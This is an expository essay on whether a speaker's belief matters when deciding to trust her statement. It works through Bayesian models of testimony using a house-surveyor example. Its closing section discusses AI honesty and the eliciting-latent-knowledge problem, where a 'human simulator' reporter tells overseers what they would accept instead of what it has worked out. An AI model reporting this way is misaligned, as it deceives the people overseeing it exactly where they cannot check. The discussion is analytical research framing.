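# Correct but not truthful: whether a speaker's belief in what she says should affect decisions to trust her

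## Correct statements and truthful speakers

A statement is correct if it is true, and a speaker is truthful if she asserts what she believes to be true. The two usually go together, because people are right about most everyday matters and mostly say what they think. But a speaker can be sincere and mistaken, or say something she believes is false that turns out to be true. Philosophers have discussed such cases mainly to define lying. The cases also raise the practical question of whether a listener deciding how to act on a statement should care if the speaker believes it. Epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief), probability theory and the economics of communication are all relevant to this question, and artificial intelligence researchers have recently drawn the same distinction.

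A man who is about to buy a house cannot judge the roof himself, so he hires a surveyor. She tells him that the roof is sound, and he must decide whether to sign. She could say this whether or not the roof is sound, and whether or not she believes it is.

### Four combinations

| | She believes the roof is sound (truthful) | She believes the roof is rotten (untruthful) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The roof is sound (correct)** | She examined the rafters, found them dry and reports it. | She mistook old stains for rot, and keeps quiet about them because the seller has promised her a fee if the sale goes through. |
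| **The roof is rotten (false)** | She examined the rafters with care, but the rot sits behind boarding that she could not remove. | She found the rot and keeps quiet about it for the sake of the same fee. |

A false but truthful report is an honest mistake. Tuzet gives a courtroom example in *Truthful Liars*. Theodore, a witness, has good evidence that Anastasia killed Basil and testifies that she did, but Sophia was the killer. Theodore has misled the court, but few people would say that he lied.

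Correct but untruthful reports are stranger. Philosophers have returned several times to one example, Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". During the Spanish Civil War, the Fascists condemn a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, to death, then offer him his life if he will say where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins outside the city, but he tells the officers that Gris is in the cemetery, because it amuses him to imagine them lifting up tombstones. Gris, however, has quarrelled with his cousin and moved to the cemetery, where the soldiers find him in the gravediggers' shack. Ibbieta escapes the firing squad. His interrogators found Gris by acting on a statement that Ibbieta believed to be false.

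Ibbieta lied under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) presents as the traditional definition. On that definition, to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The statement need not actually be false. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition does require falsity, and some philosophers agree with it. Tuzet imagines a second Theodore who believes Anastasia innocent but wants her convicted, and so swears that he saw her commit the killing. In fact, she is the killer. If a lie must be false, Tuzet remarks, this Theodore is only a "wishful liar", who tried to lie and failed. Experimenters have since asked ordinary people which of these views they hold, but a listener can leave the matter open. "Untruthful" means only that the speaker asserts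 what she believes to be false, which describes Ibbieta whatever the right definition of a lie is.

Likewise, a speaker can be truthful and still mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. She knows this is true, but she also went out with him the night before. Philosophers call her answer a palter, a statement that the speaker believes but makes in order to mislead. The surveyor could palter by replying that the owner had the tiles replaced last spring, which is true, when she knows that the rafters underneath are rotten. She would have said only what she believes, but the buyer would still be misled about his roof.

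### The indifferent speaker

All four surveyors in the table have a view about the roof, and that view guides what they say, whether they report it or hide it. Now suppose another surveyor never checks the roof and writes "the roof is sound" in every report, because buyers like to read it and sellers recommend her. She is not lying, since she does not think the roof is rotten, and she may have no view about it at all.

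In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. He argues that a liar has to think she knows the truth in order to steer her listener away from it. So the liar and the truthful speaker both pay attention to the facts, while the bullshitter cares about them only so far as they affect her chances of getting away with what she says. Frankfurt gives the example of Ludwig Wittgenstein visiting a friend in a nursing home after she had her tonsils out. When she said she felt like a dog that had been run over, he answered in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein objected less to her getting her feelings wrong than to her not even trying to get them right.

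Bullshit can therefore be correct. Frankfurt writes that its essence is "not that it is false but that it is phony", and he compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still a counterfeit because of how it was made. If nine in ten roofs in the surveyor's town are sound, and she reports that every roof is sound without looking at any, nine in ten of her reports are correct.

Critics have objected that some bullshitters take great care to say only true things, so unconcern with truth cannot be the essence of bullshit. That is a fair point about the word, but a listener needs only the narrower notion of an indifferent speaker, whose statement does not depend on what she believes to be true. Such a speaker may still believe what she says. The surveyor who stays on the ground might, if pressed, suppose that the roof is probably fine, but she would have written the same sentence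 if she had believed the opposite.

### "Truthful", "honest", "sincere"

Writers on this subject use the same terms differently. Bernard Williams, a moral philosopher, uses "truthfulness" more broadly than the definition above. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he says it rests on two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy means that "you do the best you can to acquire true beliefs", and Sincerity means that what you say reveals what you believe. Each is worth little alone. As Levine notes in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, it is not much good to be sincere about childish fantasies, or to work hard at understanding the world and keep the results to yourself. A review of Williams's book in The New York Review of Books describes a man who sincerely believes that cigarettes are harmless because he has wishfully ignored the best evidence. He fails in Accuracy,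 whereas a man who knows the danger and denies it fails in Sincerity.

Even someone who has both virtues can be wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Truth and Truthfulness* gives the example of a lookout who shouts that a bear is coming when it is really an enemy in a very good bear suit. His warning is false, but he is truthful by Williams's standards because he was as careful as he could be and said what he thought.

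Williams's broad sense of "truthful" suits his subject, which is what we value in people who deal in truths. But the buyer needs to ask separately whether the surveyor's opinion of the roof is likely to be right and whether she is telling him that opinion. If "truthful" covered both, an argument that truthfulness matters could rest entirely on the first. This report therefore uses "truthful" in the narrow sense, which is close to Williams's Sincerity but not as wide, since his chapter on Sincerity deals with "other styles of deceit" besides lying, such as paltering. "Competence" means the chance that the speaker's belief on the matter is right. It is not quite Williams's Accuracy, which is a matter of effort, because a surveyor who does her best with a weak torch may still miss half the rot.

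The AI literature has a different habit, and anyone who moves between the two should be warned about it. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards on what AI systems may state, define three properties:

- a system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true;
- it is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes it;
- it is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

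Honesty and undeludedness together imply truthfulness, since one can go from statement to belief and from belief to fact. The reverse does not hold. Ibbieta's one statement about Gris was true although he did not believe it and was wrong about where Gris was. So what Evans and colleagues call "truthful" is what the present terminology calls "correct", and what they call "honest" is what it calls "truthful". (Tuzet's title has the same twist: his truthful liar is a liar whose statement is correct.)

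Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the AI usage exactly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose someone asks an agent for the value of a variable *Y*, and the agent answers *y*. The answer is truthful if and only if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if and only if no other value of *Y* is more probable than *y*, given the agent's own beliefs and observations. They also prove theorems about when truthfulness and honesty coincide, which bear on what we can infer from a record of correct answers.

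An honest answer in this sense is the speaker's best guess, which she may not believe. Suppose the surveyor thinks it 40 per cent likely that the roof is sound, 35 per cent that it needs small repairs and 25 per cent that it is rotten. By this definition, she answers honestly if she says "sound" when asked which of the three it is, but she would have to say "not sound" if asked only whether the roof is sound, because she thinks it 60 per cent likely that it isn't. In ordinary talk, a surveyor who flatly told a buyer that the roof was sound when she was only 40 per cent confident would not be saying what she believes.

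### Three decisions

The question of whether to trust the surveyor combines at least three decisions the buyer might face. He has to decide whether to act on this statement by signing. He may have to decide whether to rely on her again when he or a friend buys another house. And if he learns more about what she did, he may have to decide whether to hold her answerable by reproaching her, demanding his money back or going to court.

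These can differ in a single case. Suppose he signs, the roof is sound, and a year later he learns that she had thought it rotten and kept quiet for the fee. The purchase has gone well. (Whether he was wise to sign depends on what he could have known that day, not on how the roof turned out.) But he would be foolish to hire her again. She misread the stains and was willing to hide what she thought she had found, and the two faults cancelled out only by luck. Next time he needs her to be reliable, meaning that her statements, rather than her beliefs, track the facts, and one statement that was true by luck is poor evidence of that. The officers in "The Wall" would make the same mistake if they took Ibbieta on as an informer.

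Whether he can hold her answerable when she has done him no harm depends on what a speaker takes on by asserting something, which is disputed. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that she takes responsibility for its truth, and is liable to a social or legal penalty if it is not true, unless she has "a definite and sufficient excuse". As Tuzet reconstructs it, the likely reason for this rule is that people act on assertions, and others can suffer when those assertions are false, like a defendant convicted on false testimony. On Peirce's view the lucky surveyor is not liable, because what she said was true. Tuzet disagrees. He argues that an assertion commits the speaker to being sincere, to justifying her belief if someone asks, and to accepting what follows from that belief. The surveyor broke the first of these commitments when she said something she did not believe.

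The careful surveyor who missed the hidden rot gets nearly the opposite treatment. Acting on her word cost the buyer a great deal, but he might sensibly hire her again if rot behind boarding is rare. On Tuzet's account, she owes him an explanation, and she can give one. Tuzet makes an exception for speakers who are obliged to get the answer right, not merely to take proper care. They are responsible for a false statement even when they were neither dishonest nor negligent. A surveyor who had guaranteed her findings would presumably be one of them.

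### Two answers

One answer to the buyer's question is that his decision should depend only on whether the surveyor's statement is true. He should buy if the roof is sound and walk away or bargain if it is rotten, because a rotten roof will leak whatever she believes about it.

Evans and colleagues defend something close to this for AI systems. They would have evaluators check whether what a system states is true, not whether the system believes it. Their reasons are partly practical, since it is unclear what it means for some systems to believe anything, and a developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. They also argue that the harm done by a falsehood does not depend on whether the speaker believed it, and that a speaker who gains by a false statement can satisfy a rule requiring only sincerity by coming to believe the statement. People do this too. For example, a surveyor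 whose income depends on completed sales may gradually come to believe that faulty roofs are sound. A company's statement can also satisfy such a rule if its spokeswoman sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false.

These are good reasons, but they apply better to someone judging statements than to the buyer. A body that enforces a standard can often investigate the facts afterwards, and it can penalise what Evans and colleagues call negligent falsehoods, statements that the system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. The buyer has to decide beforehand, and he needs the surveyor because he cannot check the roof himself.

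The other answer is that her belief matters too. She has been on the roof and he has not, so he can learn what she found there only if what she says depends on what she thinks. Friedl and colleagues describe the same problem in training AI systems. Developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, but the answers they most want are about things they cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues add that it may be too much to ask that an agent's answers always be true, since no agent knows everything. An agent can, however, always report its best guess.

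A defender of the first answer can accept nearly all of this. He will say that if the surveyor's belief matters because it is connected with the state of the roof, then it matters only as evidence, and a buyer who has better evidence about the roof can ignore it. His opponent can reply that buyers seldom have better evidence, and that even a buyer who has it and can safely sign must still decide whether to hire the surveyor again and whether she has wronged him.

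## How a statement should change a decision, and when the speaker's belief adds nothing

How much those two answers disagree depends on how a statement changes the buyer's view of the roof, and probability theory has an exact rule for this change.

### From a statement to a decision

Suppose that half the roofs in houses like this one are sound, and the buyer knows that the surveyor reports 82 per cent of sound roofs as sound, and 18 per cent of rotten ones. If she inspected a hundred of these houses, she would report 41 of the 50 sound roofs as sound, and 9 of the 50 rotten ones, so 41 of her 50 reports of "sound" would be correct. So when she says his roof is sound, the buyer should raise his probability that it is sound from 50 to 82 per cent.

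For other starting points it is easier to work in odds, meaning the probability that the roof is sound divided by the probability that it is rotten. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are his odds before she spoke, and the posterior odds are those he should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely she is to make the statement if it is correct than if it is false. Here it is 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6.

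The rule follows from multiplying probabilities. The probability that the roof is sound and she says so is the prior probability of a sound roof times the probability that she calls a sound roof sound. The probability that the roof is rotten and she calls it sound is the prior probability of a rotten roof times the probability that she calls a rotten roof sound. Once she has said "sound", one of these two must have happened, so the new odds that the roof is sound are the first product divided by the second.

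The prior odds can matter more than the speaker. In an example from *Credal Probability*, two children tell their parent how a fair coin landed in three tosses. Sherry says it came up heads three times, and Orin says twice. The probability of three heads is one in eight, and the probability of two is three in eight. If the children are equally reliable, their reports cancel out, and the parent should think Orin's number three times as probable as Sherry's.

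The French mathematician Laplace gives a starker case in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his 1820 treatise on probability. An urn holds one white ball and many black ones, and a witness reports that the white ball was drawn. If there are 99 black balls and the witness is right 82 per cent of the time, the report raises the odds on white from 1:99 to only about 1:22, so the ball was almost certainly black. Laplace concluded that extraordinary facts weaken the belief we owe to witnesses.

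Whether the buyer should sign depends on what he could gain or lose, as well as on the probability that the roof is sound. Suppose he gains 1 unit (perhaps ten thousand pounds) by buying a house with a sound roof, loses 3 by buying one with a rotten roof, and neither gains nor loses by walking away. If *q* is his probability that the roof is sound, signing is worth *q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 3 on average, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.75. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. At 0.82, he should sign, because signing is worth 0.28 on average. If only a third of such roofs had been sound, the same report from the same surveyor would have brought his probability to about 0.69, and he should have walked away.

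Real decisions usually have more steps. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* credits the legal scholar Wigmore with noticing that most reasoning from evidence runs through several stages. Suppose a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene. The court has to judge whether he was there before it can consider what his presence implies about his guilt. Likewise, the buyer has to judge the condition of the roof from the surveyor's report, and then judge whether a house with that roof is worth its price. The surveyor's belief about the roof bears on the first of these judgments.

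Yet her belief does not appear in the rule, because the likelihoods already average over it. The 82 per cent chance that she calls a sound roof sound includes cases where she judged it correctly and said what she thought, and cases where she misjudged it and then lied. The 18 per cent chance that she calls a rotten roof sound includes honest mistakes and cases where she hid what she found. For each condition of the roof, the buyer could take everything she might believe, multiply the probability of each belief by the probability that she would then call the roof sound, and add the results. He would get the same 82 and 18. So if he knows those two numbers and nothing else about her, he loses nothing by leaving her belief out.

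This supports the view that only the truth of the statement matters. But averaging is harmless only while the buyer has no better information. If he could find out what she believed about this particular roof, he might make a better decision.

### When her belief adds nothing

Suppose that the buyer hears the report and then learns that the surveyor believes it. This tells him nothing more about the roof if

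P(sound | she says "sound") = P(sound | she says "sound" and believes it)

where the bar means "given". Anything else he knows counts as given on both sides. When the two probabilities are equal, her statement screens off her belief. It would then make no difference either if he learned that she did not believe it, because the probability on the left is a weighted average of the probabilities for the two cases. If one of them equals the average, so must the other.

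The clearest case is a buyer who can recognize rot and has already taken the boarding off and looked at every rafter himself. The speaker's opinion will hardly affect his decision.

A less obvious case is a surveyor who reads out a gauge. She pushes a damp meter into a rafter and calls out "14 per cent". The number is informative because the timber affects the meter and she reads the meter aloud. The reading would be just as good if she thought damp meters were nonsense, or suspected that the roof was rotten because old roofs often are. But she has to report the dial as she sees it, so her belief about the dial still matters. Her opinion of the roof also must not rest on anything relevant that the buyer lacks. If she doubts the reading because she saw the meter fall off a ladder that morning, the buyer should want to hear it, because her doubt is evidence about the meter.

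Someone who reads a colleague's report over the phone is in the same position as the surveyor with the meter. A teacher who passes on a textbook account of evolution that she rejects may be in that position too. Philosophers use her case to ask whether her pupils gain knowledge.

Her belief also adds nothing if it is no better than a guess, or if the buyer is already certain that she says what she thinks, since he can then infer her belief from her statement.

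Usually, though, the equality fails. The surveyor sees signs of the timber's condition, forms a belief, and says something because of that belief. If the state of the roof affects her words only in this way, then her belief screens off her statement, and not the other way round. A buyer who already knew what she believed would learn nothing more about the roof from what she said.

The same reasoning explains why a good argument can make its author's standing irrelevant. Suppose a famous engineer and a first-year student each tell the buyer that a beam will hold. If he has nothing else to go on, he should give the engineer's word far more weight. Now suppose each hands him the same full calculation, and he can follow every line. The engineer's fame was a reason to expect that she had a good calculation, but it adds nothing once he can check the calculation himself. Hahn, Harris and Corner,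 in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, remark that traditional ways of evaluating arguments do not cover the reliability of their source, and they use a Bayesian approach to bring the two together.

A surveyor who gives the buyer photographs and a meter reading for every rafter has done something similar. He can now reason from the signs themselves, so he depends less on whether she is telling him what she thinks, unless he cannot tell rot from shadow in a photograph and has to take her word. Even a buyer who can read the photographs still depends on her somewhat, because only she knows whether she left one out. The engineer keeps a small advantage over the student for a related reason, since she is more likely to have heard of beams like this one that failed.

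### Two surveyors who are equally reliable

Buyers rarely know how often a surveyor's reports are correct, but they may have some idea of how good her judgement is and how likely she is to say what she thinks. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) models arguments from expert opinion and represents the expert's expertise and trustworthiness separately. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), a blog post that borrows a scheme from the evidence scholar David Schum, divides a witness's credibility into veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity. Veracity concerns whether the witness believed what he testified. Objectivity and sensitivity concern how he came to believe it, so they belong to what this report calls competence.

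Let *c* be the surveyor's competence and *t* the probability that she is truthful. Assume for now that when she is untruthful she says the opposite of what she believes, and that she is no more likely to lie when she is mistaken than when she is right. Her statement can then be correct in two ways. She can be right and say what she thinks, with probability *tc*. Or she can be wrong and also lie, like Ibbieta, with probability (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*). Altogether,

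P(her statement is correct) = *tc* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)

Laplace gives the same formula in different letters. If *c* and *t* are the same for sound and rotten roofs, the likelihood ratio is this probability divided by one minus that probability.

Suppose surveyor A always says what she thinks and judges 82 per cent of roofs correctly (*t* = 1, *c* = 0.82). Surveyor B judges 90 per cent of roofs correctly but says what she thinks only 90 per cent of the time, so her reports are also correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A buyer who starts at even odds and hears "sound" from either surveyor should move to 0.82, which makes signing worth 0.28 to him. For that one statement, he has no reason to prefer A to B.

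The difference appears when he can learn more. With A, he already knows that she believes what she says, so he has nothing to learn, but with B he could learn a good deal.

| B says "sound", and the buyer | Probability that the roof is sound | Best choice | Worth to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| knows nothing more | 0.82 | sign | 0.28 |
| learns that she was truthful | 0.90 | sign | 0.60 |
| learns that she was not | 0.10 | walk away | 0 |

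If she was truthful, she thinks that the roof is sound, and she is right nine times in ten. If she was not, she thinks that it is rotten, and she is right about that nine times in ten too. A buyer who found out each time whether she was truthful would sign after 90 per cent of her "sound" reports, for an average gain of 0.60, and walk away from the rest. Each "sound" report would then be worth 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.54, instead of 0.28. The extra 0.26 is the most he should pay, per report, for a method of finding out that never failed. (He could also rescue a few good houses that B had falsely called rotten, which this figure leaves out.)

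If B becomes less truthful, perhaps because a seller starts paying her, her word quickly loses value even if her judgement stays as good. Once *t* falls below about 0.81, her reports are correct less than 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer should no longer sign on her word alone. If *t* falls to 0.5, her reports are correct with probability 0.45 + 0.05, or one half, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her word is worthless. But her opinion is still right nine times in ten, so knowing whether she was giving it would be worth 0.30 per "sound" report. If she always lied, her word would become useful again to anyone who knew this, because he could believe the opposite.

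So her belief can be informative when her statement is not, but it can also be informative about the roof without affecting what the buyer should do. Suppose he is only deciding whether to pay a small fee to reserve the house, where he stands to gain 10 if the roof is sound and lose 1 if it is not. He should pay if the probability of a sound roof is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Learning whether B believes her report would change his probability a lot, but even if he learned that she was lying, it would still be 0.10, so he should pay the fee either way.

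Other evidence can have the same effect. Suppose a builder whom the buyer trusts has already looked at the roof, and his findings alone make the odds 27 to 1 that it is sound. If the buyer then learns that B thinks it is rotten, he should divide those odds by nine, which gives 3 to 1, exactly the threshold for signing. If the builder's findings were any stronger, the buyer could sign whatever B thought. (This assumes that B and the builder do not tend to make the same mistakes. If both missed the rot behind the boarding, her agreement with him would be much weaker evidence that the roof is sound.) A defender of the view that only the truth of a statement matters said that a buyer with better evidence could ignore what the surveyor believes, but for a surveyor as competent as B and a house with these stakes, that evidence would have to make the odds at least 27 to 1.

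### What one rate of correctness leaves out

The formula for *t* and *c* assumes that there are only two things to say. Laplace, who knew how much depends on this, also considered an urn of numbered tickets, where a witness announces which number was drawn. Suppose there are 100 tickets, and a witness with B's competence and truthfulness announces number 37. A mistake or a lie could produce any of 99 numbers, so a witness who is both mistaken and lying will rarely name the right one. The term (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*) therefore has to be divided by 99, and the probability that 37 was drawn is about 0.81.

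If the same witness announces that the one white ball was drawn from among 99 black ones, we should be only about 4 per cent confident that it was. Yet drawing the white ball and drawing ticket 37 each had a prior probability of one in a hundred. The difference arises because any error about a black ball produces a false report of "white", whereas an error about the tickets rarely produces a false report of "37". The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.6 for "white" and over 400 for "37". Laplace assumed that errors and lies are spread evenly over all the other tickets. He admitted that a witness is more likely to confuse tickets that look alike and that a liar may have a motive for naming a certain one, but he thought it would be very difficult to put all this into a formula.

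A motive to lie matters even when a speaker has only two possible reports, because it usually leads her to lie in one direction. Suppose a surveyor judges 90 per cent of roofs correctly and always reports that a roof is sound when she thinks it is. When she thinks it is rotten, she takes a fee to call it sound one time in five. At even prior odds, 82 per cent of her reports are correct and 10 per cent are untruthful, just like B's. But her two reports deserve different weights. She says "sound" about 92 per cent of sound roofs and 28 per cent of rotten ones, so that report should raise the buyer's probability that the roof is sound only to about 0.77, which barely justifies signing. If she says "rotten", he can be 90 per cent sure that it is, because nobody pays her to call a sound roof rotten.

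*The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* objects more broadly to giving each witness a single reliability factor, a practice it traces to a formula proposed by Condorcet. The formula leaves out many relevant details of the situation in which someone testifies. Many late nineteenth-century thinkers, including John Venn, gave up on analysing testimony with probabilities, which seems too drastic. The paid surveyor is a problem for the single factor but not for the rule, which needs only the probability that she would make her statement if the roof were sound and the probability that she would make it if the roof were rotten. A buyer can estimate these separately, and he should consider her motives when he does.

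### The surveyor who always says "sound"

Statements can even be correct at a high rate when they carry no information. In a town where 82 per cent of roofs are sound, a surveyor who calls every roof sound is correct 82 per cent of the time, as often as A and B. But she says "sound" whether the roof is sound or rotten, so her likelihood ratio is 1. The buyer thought the roof was 82 per cent likely to be sound before he hired her, and he should think the same afterwards. He may well be right to sign, as he would have been without her report.

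B would be much more useful in this town. If she said "sound", the buyer's confidence that the roof was sound would rise from 82 to about 95 per cent. If she said "rotten", it would fall to 50 per cent, well below the threshold for signing. Without a surveyor, he would sign every time and gain 0.28 on average. With B's reports, he would sign only when she said "sound", and would average about 0.58 per house, counting the ones he turned down. Most of the benefit comes from the houses with bad roofs that she keeps him from buying, which the surveyor who always says "sound" never does.

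Whether her belief would help the buyer depends on whether she has looked at the roof. If she writes her reports from the car, her belief is probably no better informed than his, and learning it would not help him. But suppose she inspects every roof as carefully as B, forms an opinion that is right nine times in ten, and then writes "sound" whatever she found. Her report is still worthless, but if he learned that she privately thought the roof rotten, his probability that it was sound should fall from 82 to about 34 per cent. These two indifferent speakers have the same record of reports, but only the second knows something useful to him.

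### Models of partly reliable sources

All these calculations assume known values of *t* and *c*, or of the likelihoods. Philosophers and psychologists have built Bayesian models for listeners who do not know how reliable a source is. These models differ in how they treat lying, and most do not represent the speaker's beliefs separately.

*Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann 2005) surveys several models of such sources. One uses only the rates of positive reports when a hypothesis is true and when it is false, as doctors do with medical tests. In another, which goes back to Laplace, a source is never mistaken and either tells the truth or lies. If three independent witnesses of this kind, each with an 82 per cent chance of telling the truth, all say the same thing, then either all three are truthful or all three are lying. Starting from even odds, the probability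 that they are right is about 99 per cent. A third model describes some computer tests for prime numbers. Such a test always answers "prime" for a prime but sometimes does so for other numbers too, so only "not prime" is conclusive.

Haenni and Hartmann also insist that a model represents what we know about a source, which may be quite different from how the source really works. B knows whether she is lying about this roof, but the 0.9 describes what the buyer knows about her. It can change when he learns more, even if she hasn't changed.

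The most influential of these models is in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They suppose that an instrument is either reliable, and always reports correctly, or unreliable, and gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whatever the facts are. The listener does not know which kind it is, and assigns probability *r* to its being reliable. If *r* is 0.64, *a* is 0.5 and the prior odds are even, a positive report is correct with probability 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5, which is again 0.82.

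Bovens and Hartmann had scientific instruments in mind, and instruments have no beliefs to report or conceal. When we apply the model to people, "reliable" has to mean both competent and truthful. The unreliable source is like the indifferent speaker. The model doesn't include anyone like B, who says the reverse of what she thinks when she lies and is therefore usually wrong. A buyer who learned that B was lying would lower his probability to 0.10, but in this model he can never go below the probability he started with, because the worst thing he can discover about a source is that it answers at random. This does no harm when he weighs a single report, provided that the likelihood ratio is right, but it causes problems when he learns something about the speaker's honesty.

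The model does handle sources that say yes to everything well. Suppose that the buyer wants to know whether the previous owner looked after the house, and starts at even odds. Careful owners reline the chimney 30 per cent of the time and replace the gutters just as often, while careless owners do each 10 per cent of the time. The buyer thinks it equally likely that the surveyor is reliable or that she answers at random, and if she answers at random, she says yes nine times in ten. She tells him that the owner relined the chimney, and his probability that the owner was careful rises to about 55 per cent. Then she tells him that the owner also replaced the gutters, and it falls to about 52 per cent. Each repair is evidence of a careful owner, but both are uncommon, and two yeses in a row make it much more likely that she is answering at random. Bovens and Hartmann derive the general conditions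 for this effect.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. He finds that some of their surprising results about varied evidence no longer follow if such sources are systematically biased instead. A surveyor paid by a seller is surely better modelled as biased than as answering at random.

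The philosopher Erik Olsson has proposed a model that allows for liars. In it, a listener assigns probabilities to every degree of reliability a source might have, from always right, through random, to always wrong. Reliability here depends on whether the speaker's statements are true, not on whether she believes them. The model therefore treats a surveyor who always lies about her accurate beliefs the same as one who sincerely reports readings from a meter with its scale printed backwards. The two are equally useful to a listener who knows how to reverse what they say, though the difference between them might affect whether he hires them again.

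Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, come closer to modelling lies as such. A magician picks one of eleven coins, each with a different known bias, and a player must work out which one. Before every toss, the magician predicts how the coin will land. The player gives him a degree of trust τ between 0 and 1. She takes the probability that he says "heads" to be τ times the coin's probability of heads, plus (1 − τ) times its probability of tails. This formula has the same form as the one for *t* and *c*. When τ is one half, she learns nothing from his predictions, just as the buyer learns nothing from B when *t* is one half.

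The magician may know that a coin is biased towards heads and predict tails anyway. Trpin and colleagues call this a partial lie, because he thinks his prediction is probably false but isn't sure. The player cannot see what he thinks, so she sets τ by counting how many of his predictions have come true. Suppose he keeps predicting tails with a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the first three tosses land tails. Her trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though he thought each prediction was probably false. If the next seven tosses land heads, it falls to about 0.33. In longer simulations, partial lies eventually did more damage to the player's beliefs than outright lies, because an outright liar is soon found out. But a magician who sincerely predicted the more likely outcome when he was 80 per cent sure of it did nearly as much damage as one who predicted the less likely outcome.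 In both cases, the player treated his predictions as though he had special insight into the next toss, which he did not.

Often a listener cannot check a source's statements against the facts, and has to judge the source by whether what it says is plausible. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studies how people's views of a source and of its message affect each other. If a stranger tells the buyer that the house has no roof, the buyer will think less of the stranger. Judging sources this way seems reasonable, but it is a weak defence against liars. In computer simulations of Olsson's model, listeners heard ten reports from a source they mildly trusted, about a claim they initially thought as likely to be true as false. When the source was consistently wrong, their trust in it still rose, because each report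 made the false claim seem more likely and so made the next report seem more plausible.

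## What a record of correct statements shows about the next one

A listener who can check a source's past statements against the facts has more to go on than plausibility. But a record supports a forecast only if whatever made the past statements correct will also be at work in the next case. Without that condition, finding that 95 per cent of a surveyor's last thousand reports were correct does not justify 95 per cent confidence in her next one.

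The surveyor who calls every roof sound had as good a record as surveyor B in the town where 82 per cent of roofs are sound. If both move to a town where half the roofs are rotten, B will still be correct 82 per cent of the time, but half of the first surveyor's reports will be wrong, although she is doing what she did before.

A buyer could have told these two apart by looking separately at their reports on rotten roofs. Sometimes, though, even a close look at two records shows no difference between the speakers.

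### The believer and the checker-pleaser

Suppose a firm employs two surveyors. A senior inspector marks their reports on open roofs, where he can see all the timber, and his marks are always accurate. He does not mark reports on roofs with boarded-over rafters, because he would have to remove the boards. One surveyor, the believer, writes what she believes about each roof. The other, the checker-pleaser, writes whatever she expects the inspector would accept. On open roofs, both approaches lead to the same reports, because the inspector accepts only correct ones, and each surveyor has been correct 95 per cent of the time.

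Both can also learn something about a boarded roof by tapping the boards and pushing a probe through the gaps. The believer reports what she concludes, and we can assume for now that she is still right 95 per cent of the time. The checker-pleaser knows that the inspector would see only clean boarding, so she always writes "sound". If half the boarded roofs are rotten, she is right half the time.

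Now a buyer with a boarded roof hires one of the two. He knows her record but not which one she is, and he thinks both equally likely. If *k* of her *n* marked reports were correct, the probability of that exact run of marks is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.05<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> for either surveyor. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and his odds stay even whether she has ten marks or ten thousand. A longer record makes him surer that she is good at open roofs, but it tells him nothing about which surveyor he has. Before she reports on his roof, the probability that her report will be correct is

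½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.725

so he should expect 72.5 per cent, not 95.

That figure averages over both things she might say. If she says "rotten", she must be the believer, and he can be 95 per cent confident that the roof is rotten. If she says "sound", the odds are two to one that she is the checker-pleaser, who says so about every boarded roof, while the believer says so about only half of them. His probability that the roof is sound is then only 65 per cent. With the same stakes as before (a gain of 1 from a sound roof and a loss of 3 from a rotten one), signing would lose him 0.40 on average, whereas if he had trusted the record he would have expected to gain 0.80.

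A buyer with an open roof need not care which surveyor he has hired, because either one's report is 95 per cent likely to be correct.

Some speakers build up a good record in order to exploit it later, but the checker-pleaser may simply have learned what earns good marks.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI developers face the same difficulty, because they often train a system by marking its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem of getting a system to report the information it has about things its developers cannot see. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted video looks good. But the video would look just as good if the actions replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered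 with the camera.

The system must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly in such a case. The developers could therefore add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answered correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers need the reporter's answer. If people mark some training answers wrongly, the human simulator does better in training because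 it copies their mistakes.

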